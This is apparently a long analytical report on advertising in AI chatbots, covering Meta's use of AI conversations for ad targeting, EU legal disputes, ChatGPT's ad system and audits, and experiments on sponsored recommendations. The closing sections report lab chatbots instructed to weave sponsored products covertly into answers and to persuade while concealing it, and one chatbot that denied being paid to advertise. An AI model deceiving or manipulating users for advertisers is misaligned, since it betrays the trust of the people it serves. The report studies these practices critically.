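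Meta confirmed to Hersey and Figueiredo (2025, *Meta won't allow opt-out for AI chatbot's use to personalize ads*) that users can't opt out of having their Meta AI conversations used to personalize ads. They can ask to see fewer ads on a topic, but they can keep their conversations out of the ad system only by avoiding Meta AI. Meta justified this by saying that many people expect their activity to make what they see more relevant. This reasoning treats a question to an assistant like a click on a page, although people ask assistants about things they would never post or "like". The United States has no general federal privacy law that would require an opt-out.

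Meta's assistants have since gained access to much more. TechRepublic's *Meta’s Personal AI Agents Face EU Data and Profiling Rules* (2026) reported that by July 2026 Meta AI could connect to a user's calendar and email. In September the company launched Muse, a free assistant that carries out tasks and helps people buy things, according to Hutchinson's *Meta launches Muse personal AI* (2026). Meta advertises Muse as private, but TIME's *Meta’s Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) described internal instructions for Muse to map users and their contacts, including people who don't use it. On its July earnings call, Meta did not explain whether it might use what its agents infer about people for advertising.

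### Interests that reveal an illness

Meta says it does not use conversations about health, religious or philosophical beliefs, politics, race or ethnicity, sexual orientation or trade union membership to choose ads. The list closely follows the special categories of data in European law, even though the policy doesn't apply in the EU. Meta's promise covers only ads, while the new policy also covers recommended posts and videos.

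After a filter removes a topic, a person's other interests can still point to it. Suppose that 100,000 people ask Meta AI about hiking, and that 1,000 of them are having chemotherapy. A filter deletes whatever they say about their treatment but keeps their other interests. Because they tire easily, 400 of the 1,000 ask for short, flat trails with benches. So do 2% of the other 99,000 people, or 1,980. Someone who asks for these trails therefore has about a 17% chance of being in treatment (400 out of 2,380), compared with 1% for the whole group.

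Now suppose that half of the patients, but only 2% of everyone else, also ask about soft hats without seams. If the two interests are otherwise unrelated, about 200 patients and 40 other people will have both. A person with both interests has about an 83% chance of being in treatment, even though neither interest is about health.

The delivery algorithm only has to learn, without inferring why, that people who like flat trails and soft hats often click on ads for wigs or for a worthless "natural cure". Meta could truthfully say that it hadn't used anyone's conversation about health. These figures are invented and don't show that Meta's system behaves this way. But Target's pregnancy score came from ordinary shopping, and Kosinski and colleagues predicted sexual orientation from likes that were rarely about it.

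Meta did not explain in its announcement how it detects the excluded topics, or whether it also discards interests closely associated with them. With a broader filter, Meta would lose the trail preferences of 1,980 healthy walkers in order to protect 400 patients. It could instead check the results, as it had to do for housing ads, by testing whether people who discuss an illness go on to see more ads related to it. That test would require a record of who had discussed an illness, which is itself sensitive, but Meta solved a similar problem with race in its housing system.

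### The request to the Federal Trade Commission

On 30 October 2025, 36 privacy, consumer and children's groups, including the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), asked the FTC to stop the plan before it took effect. They made their case in EPIC's *Letter Calling for FTC Oversight and Suspension of Meta’s AI Chatbot Advertising* (2025).

The groups relied first on the FTC's 2020 order against Facebook, which followed the $5 billion fine over Cambridge Analytica. Under the order, Meta must assess the privacy risks of each new or modified practice that uses consumer data, document its safeguards, and keep records that the FTC can inspect. The groups argued that using chats for ads was plainly a new practice. They also pointed out that the order bars Meta from misrepresenting how private people's information is. Meta launched its AI assistants in September 2023 but did not disclose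 the advertising use until two years later.

Their second argument was based on the FTC's general power to act against deceptive or unfair business practices. They called the plan deceptive because people reasonably expect that a private chat won't be used for advertising unless the company clearly tells them it will be. They called it unfair because it would cause substantial harm that people could not reasonably avoid and that no benefit would outweigh.

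The argument from the order is the easiest to prove but would achieve the least, because the order requires Meta to assess and document a risky practice, and Meta could do that and still go ahead. Meta can answer the deception claim by pointing out that it announced the change in advance and excluded older chats, although the groups objected that its email to users mentioned the change in one brief sentence. The unfairness argument would matter most if it succeeded. Meta could reply that anyone can avoid the harm by not using Meta AI, but it has built the assistant into Facebook, Instagram and Messenger, and people can't control what their friends type.

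The FTC had proposed changes to the order in 2023 and later put them on hold. The groups also wanted it to finish these changes, which would ban Meta from making money from children's data except for limited purposes such as security. They also asked for guidance that companies need adults' explicit agreement before using their conversations for ads, and may not use children's conversations for ads at all.

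Meta went ahead on schedule. By June 2026 the FTC had announced no enforcement action over the practice, according to *Meta’s AI Chats Update & Privacy Backlash* (2026), an article by the marketing agency NuTech Digital.

### Meta's changing legal grounds in Europe

Under the GDPR, a company needs one of a fixed set of legal grounds to use personal data. Meta has relied on three of them for behavioural advertising, and moved to a new one each time regulators or judges rejected the last.

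| From | Meta's ground for behavioural ads | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| May 2018 | Contract with the user | Irish regulator rejected it, January 2023 |
| April 2023 | Legitimate interests | EU Court of Justice rejected it, July 2023 |
| November 2023 | Consent, with a paid ad-free alternative | European Commission fined Meta, April 2025 |
| November 2024 | Consent, with an added free option using less data | Meta revised the choice screens, January 2026 |

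Before the GDPR took effect, Meta asked users for consent. It then added a clause about ads to its terms of service and argued that it needed users' data to fulfil its contract with them. The Irish regulator, which supervises Meta because the company's European headquarters are in Dublin, at first agreed. It changed its position after other European regulators objected, Arab News reported. The regulator fined Meta €390 million and gave the company three months to comply, according to Business Standard's *EU's privacy watchdog fines Meta $414 mn for ads*.

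Meta then turned to "legitimate interests", a legal ground that lets a company use data without consent if it has a good reason and people's rights do not outweigh it. But a German case soon stopped Meta from relying on this ground too. In 2019 the German competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had banned Meta from combining data from different sources without consent. Meta challenged the ban, and the Court of Justice ruled in *Meta v Bundeskartellamt* in July 2023.

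The Court held that Meta could rely on its contract with users to justify processing their data only if it could not provide the main service without that processing, and the Court doubted that personalisation met this test. It also held that people do not reasonably expect a social network to use their data for personalised ads without their consent, even if the network is free. This left consent as the remaining legal basis. The Court ruled that a dominant company can still obtain valid consent, but people must be free to refuse without giving up the service.

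In the same ruling, the Court held that when someone's visits to other websites reveal special category data, such as health data, the stricter rules apply whether or not the company was looking for it. By that reasoning, a promise to ignore conversations about health would not be enough in the EU if the person's remaining interests revealed an illness.

### Pay or consent

The judges added that people who refuse should have an equivalent alternative, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". In November 2023 Meta began asking Europeans either to accept personalised ads or to pay for a version without ads, a choice critics called "pay or consent".

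Since March 2024, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), an EU law for the largest platforms, has also required a platform that wants to combine people's data across its services to get their consent and offer those who refuse an equivalent service that uses less data. In April 2025 the Commission ruled that Meta's two options did not meet this requirement and fined it €200 million. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2025), the decision covered only March to November 2024 because Meta had by then added a free option with "less personalised" ads. The fine was little more than 1% of the maximum, which *How will the EU DMA “pay or consent” decision impact Meta’s business?* puts at about €15.2 billion. Meta has appealed.

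In December 2025 the European Commission announced that Meta would give users an "effective choice" between full and limited personalisation (*Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads*, 2025). Meta began showing the new choice screens in January 2026. According to Meta's annual compliance report (2026), users first choose between paying and seeing ads, and those who choose ads then decide how personalised the ads will be. On a phone, avoiding ads on linked Facebook and Instagram accounts costs €12.99 a month, or about €156 a year.

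The European consumer organisation BEUC still considers the design unlawful. Its paper *Users Still Stuck in the Mud* (2026) objects that Meta shows the free option with less tracking only on a later screen, describes it in negative terms, and adds ad breaks that interrupt browsing. BEUC also expects many people to find personalised ads already selected, because Meta carried over the setting from the earlier version. Meta replies that everyone can now turn personalisation down like a "dimmer switch", and that it has gone further than the law requires.

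BEUC is right that the ad breaks make it hard to call the service equivalent. Having less data about a person may make each ad less valuable, but Meta does not have to interrupt people as a result. The Commission has not declared the new design lawful. It said it would collect evidence on how many people choose each option. In March 2026, both BEUC and a group including Check My Ads (2026) asked the Commission to impose recurring penalties.

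The amount of data used to target an ad is a poor measure of how much it reveals. Meta says that less personalised ads use 90% less data, but in the hiking example, knowing just two interests raised the chance that someone was in treatment from 1% to about 83%. Check My Ads and its co-signatories warned that AI can exploit people's vulnerabilities using only limited information.

### One assistant under different laws

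An American who tells Meta AI about a hiking holiday may see ads for boots as a result, while a German who types the same words should not. Meta can still collect the German's conversation for other uses. It announced in *Making AI Work Harder for Europeans* (2025) that it would train its models on conversations with Meta AI in the EU.

Privacy law is the most likely reason for the exclusions. Britain and South Korea both have data protection laws with strict rules on consent, but the DMA applies in neither country, so it can't explain all three exclusions. Britain kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU. South Korea's privacy regulator fined Meta in 2022 for using people's activity on other websites to target ads without valid consent, and again in 2024 over sensitive data such as religion and political views.

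Britain and the EU have similar laws, but their regulators responded differently to Meta's ad-free subscription. In September 2025 Meta announced that British users could either pay for a service without ads or accept personalised ads, with no other free option. The British regulator, the ICO, welcomed the plan, five months after the European Commission had fined Meta for offering EU users the same kind of choice.

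The exclusions may also be temporary. Meta said in its announcement that it hoped to offer the feature "everywhere soon". All three places were still excluded in June 2026, according to NuTech Digital, and by late July Meta had not announced a finished version of its personal agents for Europe. Companies often release AI products late in Europe while they deal with regulators, so a gap of several months is weak evidence of a lasting limit. The gap also does not show that Europeans are better protected from manipulation. Showing that would require comparing the ads people see and what they do afterwards.

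The terms on which Meta eventually brings the feature to Europe would be better evidence. Meta already shows Europeans a screen asking whether they want personalised ads, and it could add AI conversations to the data that a "yes" covers. NuTech Digital reported that Meta expected to need explicit consent in the EU. If Meta asks for consent and people can refuse without losing the assistant, European law will have secured a choice that Americans did not get. But that choice will protect few people if most accept because of how Meta designs the screen.

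## Advertising in ChatGPT

OpenAI began testing ads in ChatGPT in the United States on 9 February 2026. Meta uses conversations to choose ads that people see elsewhere, but OpenAI puts ads in the conversation, in a labelled box below the answer. By October it had added most of the tools that web advertisers use, including conversion tracking and customer-list targeting. It doesn't send people's conversations to the companies competing for the slot, which avoids the main privacy problem of real-time bidding. But this leaves outsiders with little evidence for checking OpenAI's other promises.

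### How OpenAI chooses an ad

Suppose the woman who wanted running shoes asks ChatGPT which pair to buy for her first half-marathon. According to OpenAI's help page *Ads in ChatGPT*, the ad system uses the topic and purpose of the conversation, the ad's text, the page it links to, and the advertiser's targeting choices. It can also use her general location and language. If ad personalisation is on, it can use her past chats, the facts ChatGPT has saved in its memory, and the ads she has clicked or hidden as well.

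Advertisers use "context hints", such as "people training for a race", to describe the conversations where they want their ads to appear. The hints guide the matching but are not exact keywords, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* guide for advertisers. In *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, Osmundson (2026) reported in October that a custom language model infers what a person wants over several messages, runs the auction and serves the ad. OpenAI says the ad system is separate from the model that writes the answers.

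This kind of matching can identify a conversation about race training even if nobody types the word "race", but it often produces irrelevant ads. SE Ranking, which sells search-marketing software, reports in *ChatGPT shows ads on 1 in 4 commercial queries* that about one ad in seven in its test had no connection to the prompt. Search Engine Land gives the example of an electricity company's ad below a question about newspaper subscriptions.

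If several ads fit, OpenAI runs a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction", which resembles the auction for the shoe shop's web ad. OpenAI recommends that advertisers paying by the click start with a maximum bid of $3 to $5. Its guide doesn't explain how the auction weighs relevance against price, so the numbers in this example are invented. A shoe shop bids $3 with a relevance of 0.5 and scores 1.5. A running app bids $4 with a relevance of 0.6, scores 2.4 and wins. The app pays 1.5 ÷ 0.6, or $2.50 a click.

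Advertising in ChatGPT is contextual when personalisation is off and behavioural when it is on, but the distinction is less clear than on a news site. A single chat can continue for months, and everything in it counts as context. ChatGPT's replies can also include details from older chats, and when personalisation is on, these personalised replies are among the signals OpenAI uses to choose ads.

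Advertisers submit their ads, hints and bids in advance, and OpenAI does the matching itself. Asad Awan, who leads OpenAI's advertising business, told aiadeconomy in *OpenAI is Opening the Window on Its Ad Ambitions* that the company has to do this because it doesn't share the conversation with advertisers. Unlike on the open web, losing bidders therefore learn nothing about the user, so a data broker like Mobilewalla could not collect profiles by bidding.

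### Repeating the web's history in eight months

OpenAI introduced its advertising tools in roughly the order in which they had appeared on the web, but much faster.

| Date in 2026 | New in ChatGPT | Earlier equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 9 February | Labelled ads, priced per thousand views | Banner ads on websites |
| 5 May | Self-serve buying and bids per click | Search ads |
| May to July | Customer-list targeting | Facebook's customer lists |
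| Early August | Bidding for clicks likely to lead to a sale | Standard at Google and Meta |
| 16 September | Chats with a business's AI agent, in testing | Sales chat on shops' websites |
| 5 October | Picture ads and more outside measurement | Display ads and measurement firms |

At first, only large companies could advertise in ChatGPT. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reported that each brand in the first test had to commit at least $200,000. OpenAI's *New ways to buy ChatGPT ads* (2026) announced a self-serve system in May, and Digiday's *OpenAI opens up ChatGPT ads manager to the U.S* reported that OpenAI had dropped its $50,000 minimum. These changes allowed small businesses and individuals to buy ads.

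Charging by the click gives OpenAI a reason to predict who will click, as it gave Google one. AdNews' *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (2026) reports that advertisers still pay for clicks after the August change, but the system now looks for clicks that are more likely to lead to a purchase or sign-up. By 31 August, most campaigns used click-based or outcome-based bidding, and OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put ad revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. This figure is recent sales projected over a full year, not the amount OpenAI had earned. The number of advertisers grew from 60,000 on 7 October to 100,000 two weeks later, according to MediaPost's *You're Not Hallucinating, ChatGPT Advertisers Jumped 67% In Just 14 Days* (2026).

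The October update, OpenAI's *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026), introduced ads with several pictures. OpenAI is testing them while people wait for ChatGPT to generate an image, and they disappear once the image is ready. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Launches Visual Ads in ChatGPT* (2026) lists more than a dozen outside companies that now help advertisers measure results. Digiday calls such outside measurement a rite of passage for ad platforms, since without it advertisers have to trust the platform's account of its own performance.

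The AI agents could make the biggest difference to how ads persuade people. In the test announced in OpenAI's *Reimagining advertising with AI*, people who click an ad can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by the business. The agent can answer their objections, and conversation persuaded people more than written messages did in the political experiments. OpenAI says the advertiser sees only the messages people send it directly. But people may forget that they have moved from an assistant to a seller when both conversations are in the same app.

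### Following people to the shop

To track conversions, a shop can put OpenAI's tracking code on its website or send sales records from its own servers through OpenAI's Conversions API. In *Technical breakdown of OpenAI's ChatGPT advertising platform and attribution system*, Buchodi traced the first method by examining traffic from phones whose users had consented to the research. Each ad arrived in the same data stream as ChatGPT's reply and carried four encrypted click tokens. On the shop's site, a tracker called OAIQ reported which products a visitor viewed, and the tokens let OpenAI connect this activity to the ad.

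The tracker can therefore send OpenAI information about what people considered buying as well as what they bought. The trackers found on chatbot sites worked in the other direction, sending information about conversations to advertising companies. TechWyse's *OpenAI Adds oCPC Bidding, Product Carousels, and Mandatory AAM Deadline* reports that on 10 June the data company LiveRamp introduced the first outside service for sending sales records between servers.

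OpenAI says it gives advertisers only aggregate results, and that better measurement helps it show more relevant ads. The second claim is hard to reconcile with its user help page, which says that ads rely on "information that stays within ChatGPT", because data on shop purchases and advertisers' customer lists come from outside ChatGPT.

OpenAI also tracks people for its own marketing. A WIRED report, reposted in Askhoma's *OpenAI Enables Marketing Cookies by Default for Free ChatGPT Users*, found that marketing settings were on by default for free users. This was apparently meant to persuade them to subscribe and to measure how well OpenAI's own ads worked. An OpenAI spokesperson told WIRED that the company works with selected marketing partners to promote its products elsewhere but does not share users' conversations with them.

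There is little public evidence on how well ads in ChatGPT work. According to Newsroom America, OpenAI cited a measurement firm's finding that WeightWatchers paid 15.3% less for each customer credited to ChatGPT ads than it usually pays through search ads. But some of those people might have joined without seeing an ad. Better evidence came from WorkMagic, which estimated the extra purchases caused by ads for the wellness brand Dose and found a statistically significant increase. OpenAI is also exploring experiments that compare sales between areas, which would separate the effect of an ad from purchases people would have made anyway. OpenAI has reason to pick flattering examples because it is promoting its ad business. MediaPost's *Data Reveals ChatGPT Ads Not Performing* (2026) reported that many agencies were disappointed with their campaigns.

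### Customer lists and 404 Media's test

In February, OpenAI promised "guardrails to prevent narrow ads targeting" (*Testing ads in ChatGPT*, 2026). PPC Land reported that by mid-May observers had found an option in OpenAI's ad manager to upload customer lists. These lists can contain email addresses, phone numbers or Android advertising identifiers, which OpenAI matches to ChatGPT users.

OpenAI's *Set up Custom Audiences for your Campaign* describes three ways to use a list. The advertiser can show a campaign only to the people on it, hide the campaign from them, or multiply its bid for them by a factor from 0.1 to 10. If the shoe shop in the earlier auction doubles its bid for past customers, its score for one of them rises from 1.5 to 3.0 and beats the running app's 2.4. The shop then pays 2.4 ÷ 0.5, or $4.80 a click. A record from outside ChatGPT has changed the ad this customer sees,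 even though OpenAI has not given the shop any information about her.

In *How ChatGPT Targets Ads To You* (Cox, 2026), the journalist Joseph Cox described testing the system for the news site 404 Media. He ran two ads in ChatGPT that read "ChatGPT isn’t private. OpenAI hires humans to read users’ chats. Learn more" and linked to 404 Media's article about contractors who read real conversations. He wrote a context hint to target people asking about privacy, ChatGPT or current technology. The test showed how easily almost anyone can target ads by the subject of people's conversations.

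Cox also pointed out that most users probably don't know advertisers can target them from an uploaded list. OpenAI replied that it deletes the files after processing, usually within 24 hours, and that being on a list does not by itself cause an ad to appear. Bot Mutiny's *ChatGPT Ad Targeting by Email and Phone Number* (2026) also reported OpenAI's statement that advertisers can't see which individuals matched. OpenAI did not answer when Cox asked whether it hashes raw addresses on upload, as Meta does. Hashing turns an address into a fixed code that hides it from a casual reader, but anyone who already has the address can produce the same code and recognise the person.

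An advertiser can target the people on a list, or change its bids for them, only if the list matches at least 25,000 ChatGPT users. OpenAI counts matches, so most uploaded lists have to be longer than that, although Cox described the minimum as a number of entries. Since September, advertisers have been able to use smaller lists to exclude people. PPC Land explains that a small inclusion list could direct ads at a handful of identifiable people, while a small exclusion list only removes them from the audience. OpenAI also requires 25,000 people to remain after exclusions, so an advertiser can't upload a large list and then exclude nearly everyone on it.

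The minimum applies to the size of the list, not the number of people who see the ad. Suppose a gym chain uploads a list that matches 25,000 members and adds a hint for "people who want to cancel a gym membership". If one member in 1,000 discusses cancelling with ChatGPT during the campaign, the ad is aimed at about 25 people. OpenAI lets advertisers add tracking codes to their links, so the gym can give this campaign its own code. When a member clicks the ad and then logs in to the gym's website, the gym can guess that this member has been thinking of leaving.

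The guess may be wrong, because hints are not exact and some ads appear in unrelated conversations. But the gym would still be inferring something about a named person's private conversation, and it could do so without OpenAI breaking its promise not to share chats. Requiring a minimum number of viewers for each combination of list and hint would reduce this risk.

OpenAI's terms also forbid advertisers from using rented lists, data from brokers and scraped contacts, according to CommPRO's *ChatGPT Ads Get Personal with New Custom Audiences*. OpenAI would find this difficult to enforce, since a bought email address looks the same as one a customer supplied. ChatGPT did not yet offer lookalike audiences in May, but PPC Land quoted an observer who pointed out that Facebook introduced them soon after customer lists.

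### Ads and neighbourhood income

*The Beginning of ChatGPT Ads*, by Lurie, Encarnación, Friedler and Metaxa, appeared on 5 August 2026 and was the first detailed outside audit of these ads. According to Communicate Online's *ChatGPT's first Ads reveal who is seeing them*, the researchers used neighbourhood characteristics to create 91 simulated accounts representing people of different incomes and racial or ethnic groups. They ran 335 prompts across more than 127,000 conversations and collected 3,602 ads from 191 advertisers.

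Accounts associated with lower incomes were more likely to receive ads. For every extra $1,000 of median household income, the odds of seeing one were multiplied by 0.98. This compounds to an 18% reduction in the odds over $10,000 and about 64% over $50,000. If an account from a poorer area saw ads in 3% of its conversations, one from an area with a median income $50,000 higher would see them in about 1.1%. The 64% estimate is uncertain because 0.98 is rounded. The true figure could be anywhere from 0.975 to 0.985, which would put the reduction over $50,000 between 53% and 72%.

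The audit does not show that OpenAI or its advertisers were trying to reach poorer people. Location may have contributed to the pattern, since OpenAI uses it to choose ads and lets advertisers target places. Differences between the simulated conversations could also explain some of it. The researchers found no significant relationship with race but cautioned that they had too few accounts to rule one out.

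The result is harder to interpret than the case of housing ads on Facebook, where people who did not see an ad lost an opportunity. Most ads in the audit were for consumer goods and similar products, so seeing more of them could be a benefit, a nuisance or a risk, depending on the product. An auditor could tell whether poorer users were worse off only by knowing which ads each group saw and what happened afterwards.

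OpenAI's pricing adds to the difference the audit measured. Only the free plan and the cheapest paid plan, Go, carry ads, so people who can afford a more expensive plan see none.

### What outsiders can check

OpenAI has made several promises about its ads, and some are much easier to check than others.

| Safeguard | Can outsiders check it? |
|---|---|
| Ads have a label and appear apart from the answer | Yes, by looking at them |
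| Ads do not influence answers | Partly, by comparing accounts with and without ads |
| No ads near personal health, mental health or politics | Partly, with test conversations |
| No ads in accounts identified as belonging to under-18s | Barely, because OpenAI decides which accounts those are |
| Advertisers do not receive chats | Partly, by buying ads and inspecting traffic from phones |
| Users can turn off personalisation | Partly, with matched accounts |
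| Users can avoid ads altogether | Yes, by changing the setting |

The evidence on how ChatGPT labels ads is favorable. The audit found the ads clearly separated from the answers, and every ad that SE Ranking saw was below the reply. *Ads inside AI* (2026), a report by Adblock Plus, which makes an ad blocker, found in tests that the ads appeared in a plain box labeled "ad". Microsoft's Copilot, by contrast, introduced its sponsored box with a sentence connected to the user's prompt.

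Placing ads in a separate box does not prove that they have no influence on the answer above. Adblock Plus found that ChatGPT sometimes recommended a competitor of the advertiser, and SE Ranking found that the advertiser was missing from the answer's cited sources in 96.37% of cases. Both results are consistent with OpenAI's promise that answers are independent of ads. A stronger test would compare ChatGPT's answers to the same questions on free accounts with ads and on free accounts with ads switched off. But this test would not detect a bias present in both groups, as there would be if OpenAI had trained the model to steer people towards shopping in general.

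OpenAI has narrowed its rule against ads near sensitive topics. In February, it excluded ads near "sensitive or regulated topics like health, mental health or politics". Its current help page refers to "personal health" and allows some health and financial companies to advertise under strict conditions. *OpenAI Allows Some Health & Finance Ads In ChatGPT* (Southern, 2026) reported in August that the ad rules had changed four times since March.

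SE Ranking found ads on 28.69% of healthcare prompts in ChatGPT, compared with 2.64% in Google's AI Mode. This does not prove that OpenAI broke its rule, because SE Ranking tested commercial prompts, and a question about the price of a dental plan need not reveal anyone's illness. But it does show that the rule's effect depends heavily on where OpenAI draws the line between a healthcare purchase and a personal health problem. A request for low-calorie dinners could be either, and a weight-loss company would want to advertise beneath it.

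OpenAI's promise not to show ads to minors covers only accounts it has identified as belonging to them. It identifies these accounts by stated age and by a prediction based on signals such as when someone uses ChatGPT and what they discuss. Outsiders don't know how often that prediction is wrong. The February test covered only logged-in adults, but OpenAI's help page now describes ads for people who are not logged in, which it says are suitable for all audiences. A child who uses ChatGPT without an account could therefore see ads.

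To check the personalisation setting, researchers could give two groups of accounts the same history of chats about hiking, turn the setting off in one group, and use each account to ask ChatGPT for a soup recipe. If the setting works, ads for hiking boots should appear only in the group with personalisation on. It would be harder to verify that ad data had been deleted, since OpenAI says it can keep deleted data on its servers for up to 30 days.

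People on the free plan can also remove ads without paying, but they then get fewer messages and lose features such as image generation. Meta likewise made the more private choice less convenient in Europe by adding ad breaks to its less personalised service. ChatGPT's temporary chats carry no ads either. Some people use ad blockers instead, and Adblock Plus counted 25 million blocked ChatGPT ads between 30 April and 17 August.

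### The European version

ChatGPT ads launched in Europe on 24 August 2026 without personalised targeting, according to *Retail took 39% of ChatGPT ads on 24% of US queries* (Rijo, 2026). OpenAI's help page confirms that personalised ads are "not initially available" in the European Economic Area (EEA) or Switzerland, so users there cannot yet opt in or out of them. OpenAI can still match ads to the current conversation.

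OpenAI also advises advertisers to avoid customer lists in campaigns aimed at these countries while personalisation is unavailable. It does not say whether its system would block such a list. A researcher with a large enough list could test this by running a campaign there.

The exception does not mention Britain, where ads launched on 11 August. Meta left Britain out when it began using AI conversations for ads, so the two companies seem to have judged the legal risk there differently. The word "initially" suggests OpenAI's European restriction may be temporary. The EU's highest court rejected Meta's legal grounds for personalised ads other than consent, so OpenAI would probably have to ask Europeans for consent before using their past chats to target ads.

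### Paying for free access

OpenAI's main argument for advertising is that it pays for free access for people who can't or won't subscribe. ChatGPT is expensive to run, and *OpenAI's New Business Model*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, cites internal projections of a $14 billion loss by the end of 2026. Free access can be very valuable to people who couldn't otherwise afford an assistant. OpenAI also argues that relevant ads help people who are already deciding what to buy, and it reported in March that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust.

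Critics worry less about the current ad boxes than about what OpenAI may do to earn more from them. Zoë Hitzig, an economist and researcher at OpenAI, resigned as the ads began. She warned in the *New York Times* that the company risked repeating Facebook's mistakes, and that people's unusually candid conversations with ChatGPT could be used to manipulate them. *Could ChatGPT Convince You to Buy Something?*, an essay on Schneier on Security, recalls that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had once called the combination of ads and AI "unsettling". It also describes widespread suspicion among users that ChatGPT's answers already contain paid placements. If suspicion is that widespread, advertising can damage trust in the answers even when OpenAI keeps ads separate from them.

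ChatGPT's ads bring in revenue at an annual rate of $1 billion. With more than a billion weekly users, that is less than a dollar per user each year, and it equals about a fourteenth of OpenAI's projected loss. To cover much more of its costs with ads, OpenAI would have to show more of them, charge more for each one or make them more effective. The last two give it a reason to collect more data and learn what persuades people. OpenAI says it puts trust ahead of revenue and doesn't optimise for time spent, but its changes since February have mostly given advertisers more ways to target ads and measure their results.

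Anthropic chose not to carry ads in its chatbot, Claude. Forrester reported that the company advertised this decision around the Super Bowl in February 2026 with the slogan "Ads are coming to AI. But not to Claude". The choice removes the pressure to please advertisers, but the company still has to charge users or limit what they get for free. Anthropic could also change this policy. Reuters Institute's *Advertising was always going to come for AI chatbots* points out that Reed Hastings of Netflix called advertising "exploitation" in 2020, and that Netflix later earned more than $1.5 billion from it in a year.

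Free access is a good reason to allow some advertising, but it does not justify every kind. OpenAI already sells ads in Europe without using past chats or, if advertisers follow its advice, customer lists. When someone asks which running shoes to buy, that one message contains the fact most useful to an advertiser. Behavioural data may still raise revenue, since they made ads more effective in the experiment on Facebook and Instagram. To justify using these data, OpenAI would need to show how much extra free access they fund, which it could estimate by comparing revenue from similar users with personalisation on and off.

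## Sponsored recommendations inside a chatbot's answer

OpenAI puts its ads in a box below ChatGPT's answer, but a company could have its chatbot recommend a sponsored product in the answer itself. Several services carried ads by January 2026, including Microsoft's Copilot and Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus, according to Schneier on Security. But Qiu and Mei reviewed the official documentation of the main AI services in May 2026 and found no service that disclosed selling mentions inside generated text. Google came closest, with labelled ads within its AI search summaries in some countries.

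Most of the evidence on sponsored recommendations in chatbot answers comes from laboratory tests. Much of it concerns advertising's oldest safeguard, the label that separates paid from unpaid content.

### Labels on articles that look like news

Sponsored recommendations resemble native advertising, which publishers have sold for years. A company pays for an article that looks like the publication's own reporting, and a label may be the only obvious difference. Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans tested such labels in two experiments, described in the University of Georgia's *Despite growth, native advertising is still difficult for consumers to recognize*. In the first, 242 people read an ordinary news story and a native ad that quoted an executive of an invented company. Only 17 (7%) recognised the ad. In the second experiment, which tracked eye movements, 17% did.

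Readers were seven times more likely to recognise an ad labelled "advertising" or "sponsored content" than one labelled "brand voice" or "presented by". 90% of readers looked at a label in the middle of the page, compared with 60% at the bottom and 40% at the top, where the FTC recommended putting it. Even 40% is more than twice the share who recognised the ads, so many people must have looked at the label without taking in what it meant.

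Boston University's *Content Confusion in an Era of Fake News* describes another experiment, in which prominent labels with explicit wording made people significantly more likely to recognize native ads. Publishers can therefore make labels more effective, but they have little reason to, because native ads get their value from resembling news.

### Products woven into the reply

Tang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *GenAI Advertising*, a study later published as *Ads that Talk Back*, built a chatbot that looked like ChatGPT and put ads in its replies. It worked in four steps:

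1. A language model matched the user's message to one of 576 topics, such as tourist destinations.
2. It wrote a profile of the user's likely age, job, interests and personality, and added to it as the conversation went on.
3. The system picked one of ten products listed for the topic. The choice was random and stood in for an auction.
4. A hidden instruction told the chatbot to work the product subtly into its reply if it was relevant.

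The researchers told 179 people in the United States that the study was about the chatbot's personality, and asked them to use the chatbot for tasks such as planning meals and drafting cover letters. Some saw no ads, some saw unlabelled ads, and some saw ads with a small blue "Sponsored" link in the corner of the reply. Each version ran on either GPT-4o or the weaker GPT-3.5, which made six groups of about 30 people.

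In the groups with ads, 67% to 88% of people noticed products or brands, but fewer realised that these were advertising. Some mistook the links for sources. About half of those shown the label said they hadn't noticed it, and only three or four people clicked on it.

People who received GPT-4o's unlabelled ads rated its answers as more credible and helpful than people who received no ads did. Labelling the ads lowered the ratings. The groups were small, so these differences are only suggestive, but if they hold, companies have an incentive to leave ads unlabelled. The chatbot advertised nearly eight times per conversation on average. A commercial service would probably advertise less often, which could make its ads harder to spot.

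About 18 people asked the chatbot about the ads, several times as many as clicked the label. One reported that the chatbot said it wasn't being paid to advertise. Another found a promotion for the design tool Canva in their cover letter. An employer would not have seen a label on the chatbot's website, and would have read the promotion as the applicant's own words.

### A hidden sponsor in a bookshop

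People can notice an ad without resisting it. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 American e-book readers to choose a book from a catalogue of 5,495. Their software secretly designated a random fifth of the books as sponsored, so people choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book about 20% of the time. Participants who used a chatbot talked to one of five leading models.

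| What people used | Chose a sponsored book | Accuracy in naming promoted books |
|---|---|---|
| Search page with sponsored books first | 22.4% | 2.9% |
| Chatbot with sponsored books first | 26.8% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot told to persuade and hide it | 40.7% | 9.5% |

Moving from a search page to a chatbot made little difference until the researchers told the chatbot to sell. With the label and warning, the chatbot's success was then 5.7 points lower, a difference that was not statistically significant. Labels may still have some effect, because the uncertainty in the two figures allows anything from a fall of about 12 points to a rise of about 1, and the two groups took part in separate studies a few weeks apart. But even a 12-point fall would have left the chatbot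 far more effective than the search page.

The chatbots' technique helps to explain why, since users can't learn from a label on the sponsored book that the chatbot has undersold the others. The chatbots wrote 67 more words about a sponsored book than about an unsponsored one, and often attached caveats to the alternatives. Conversations with more of these caveats were more likely to end in a sponsored choice, although the researchers did not vary the caveats experimentally.

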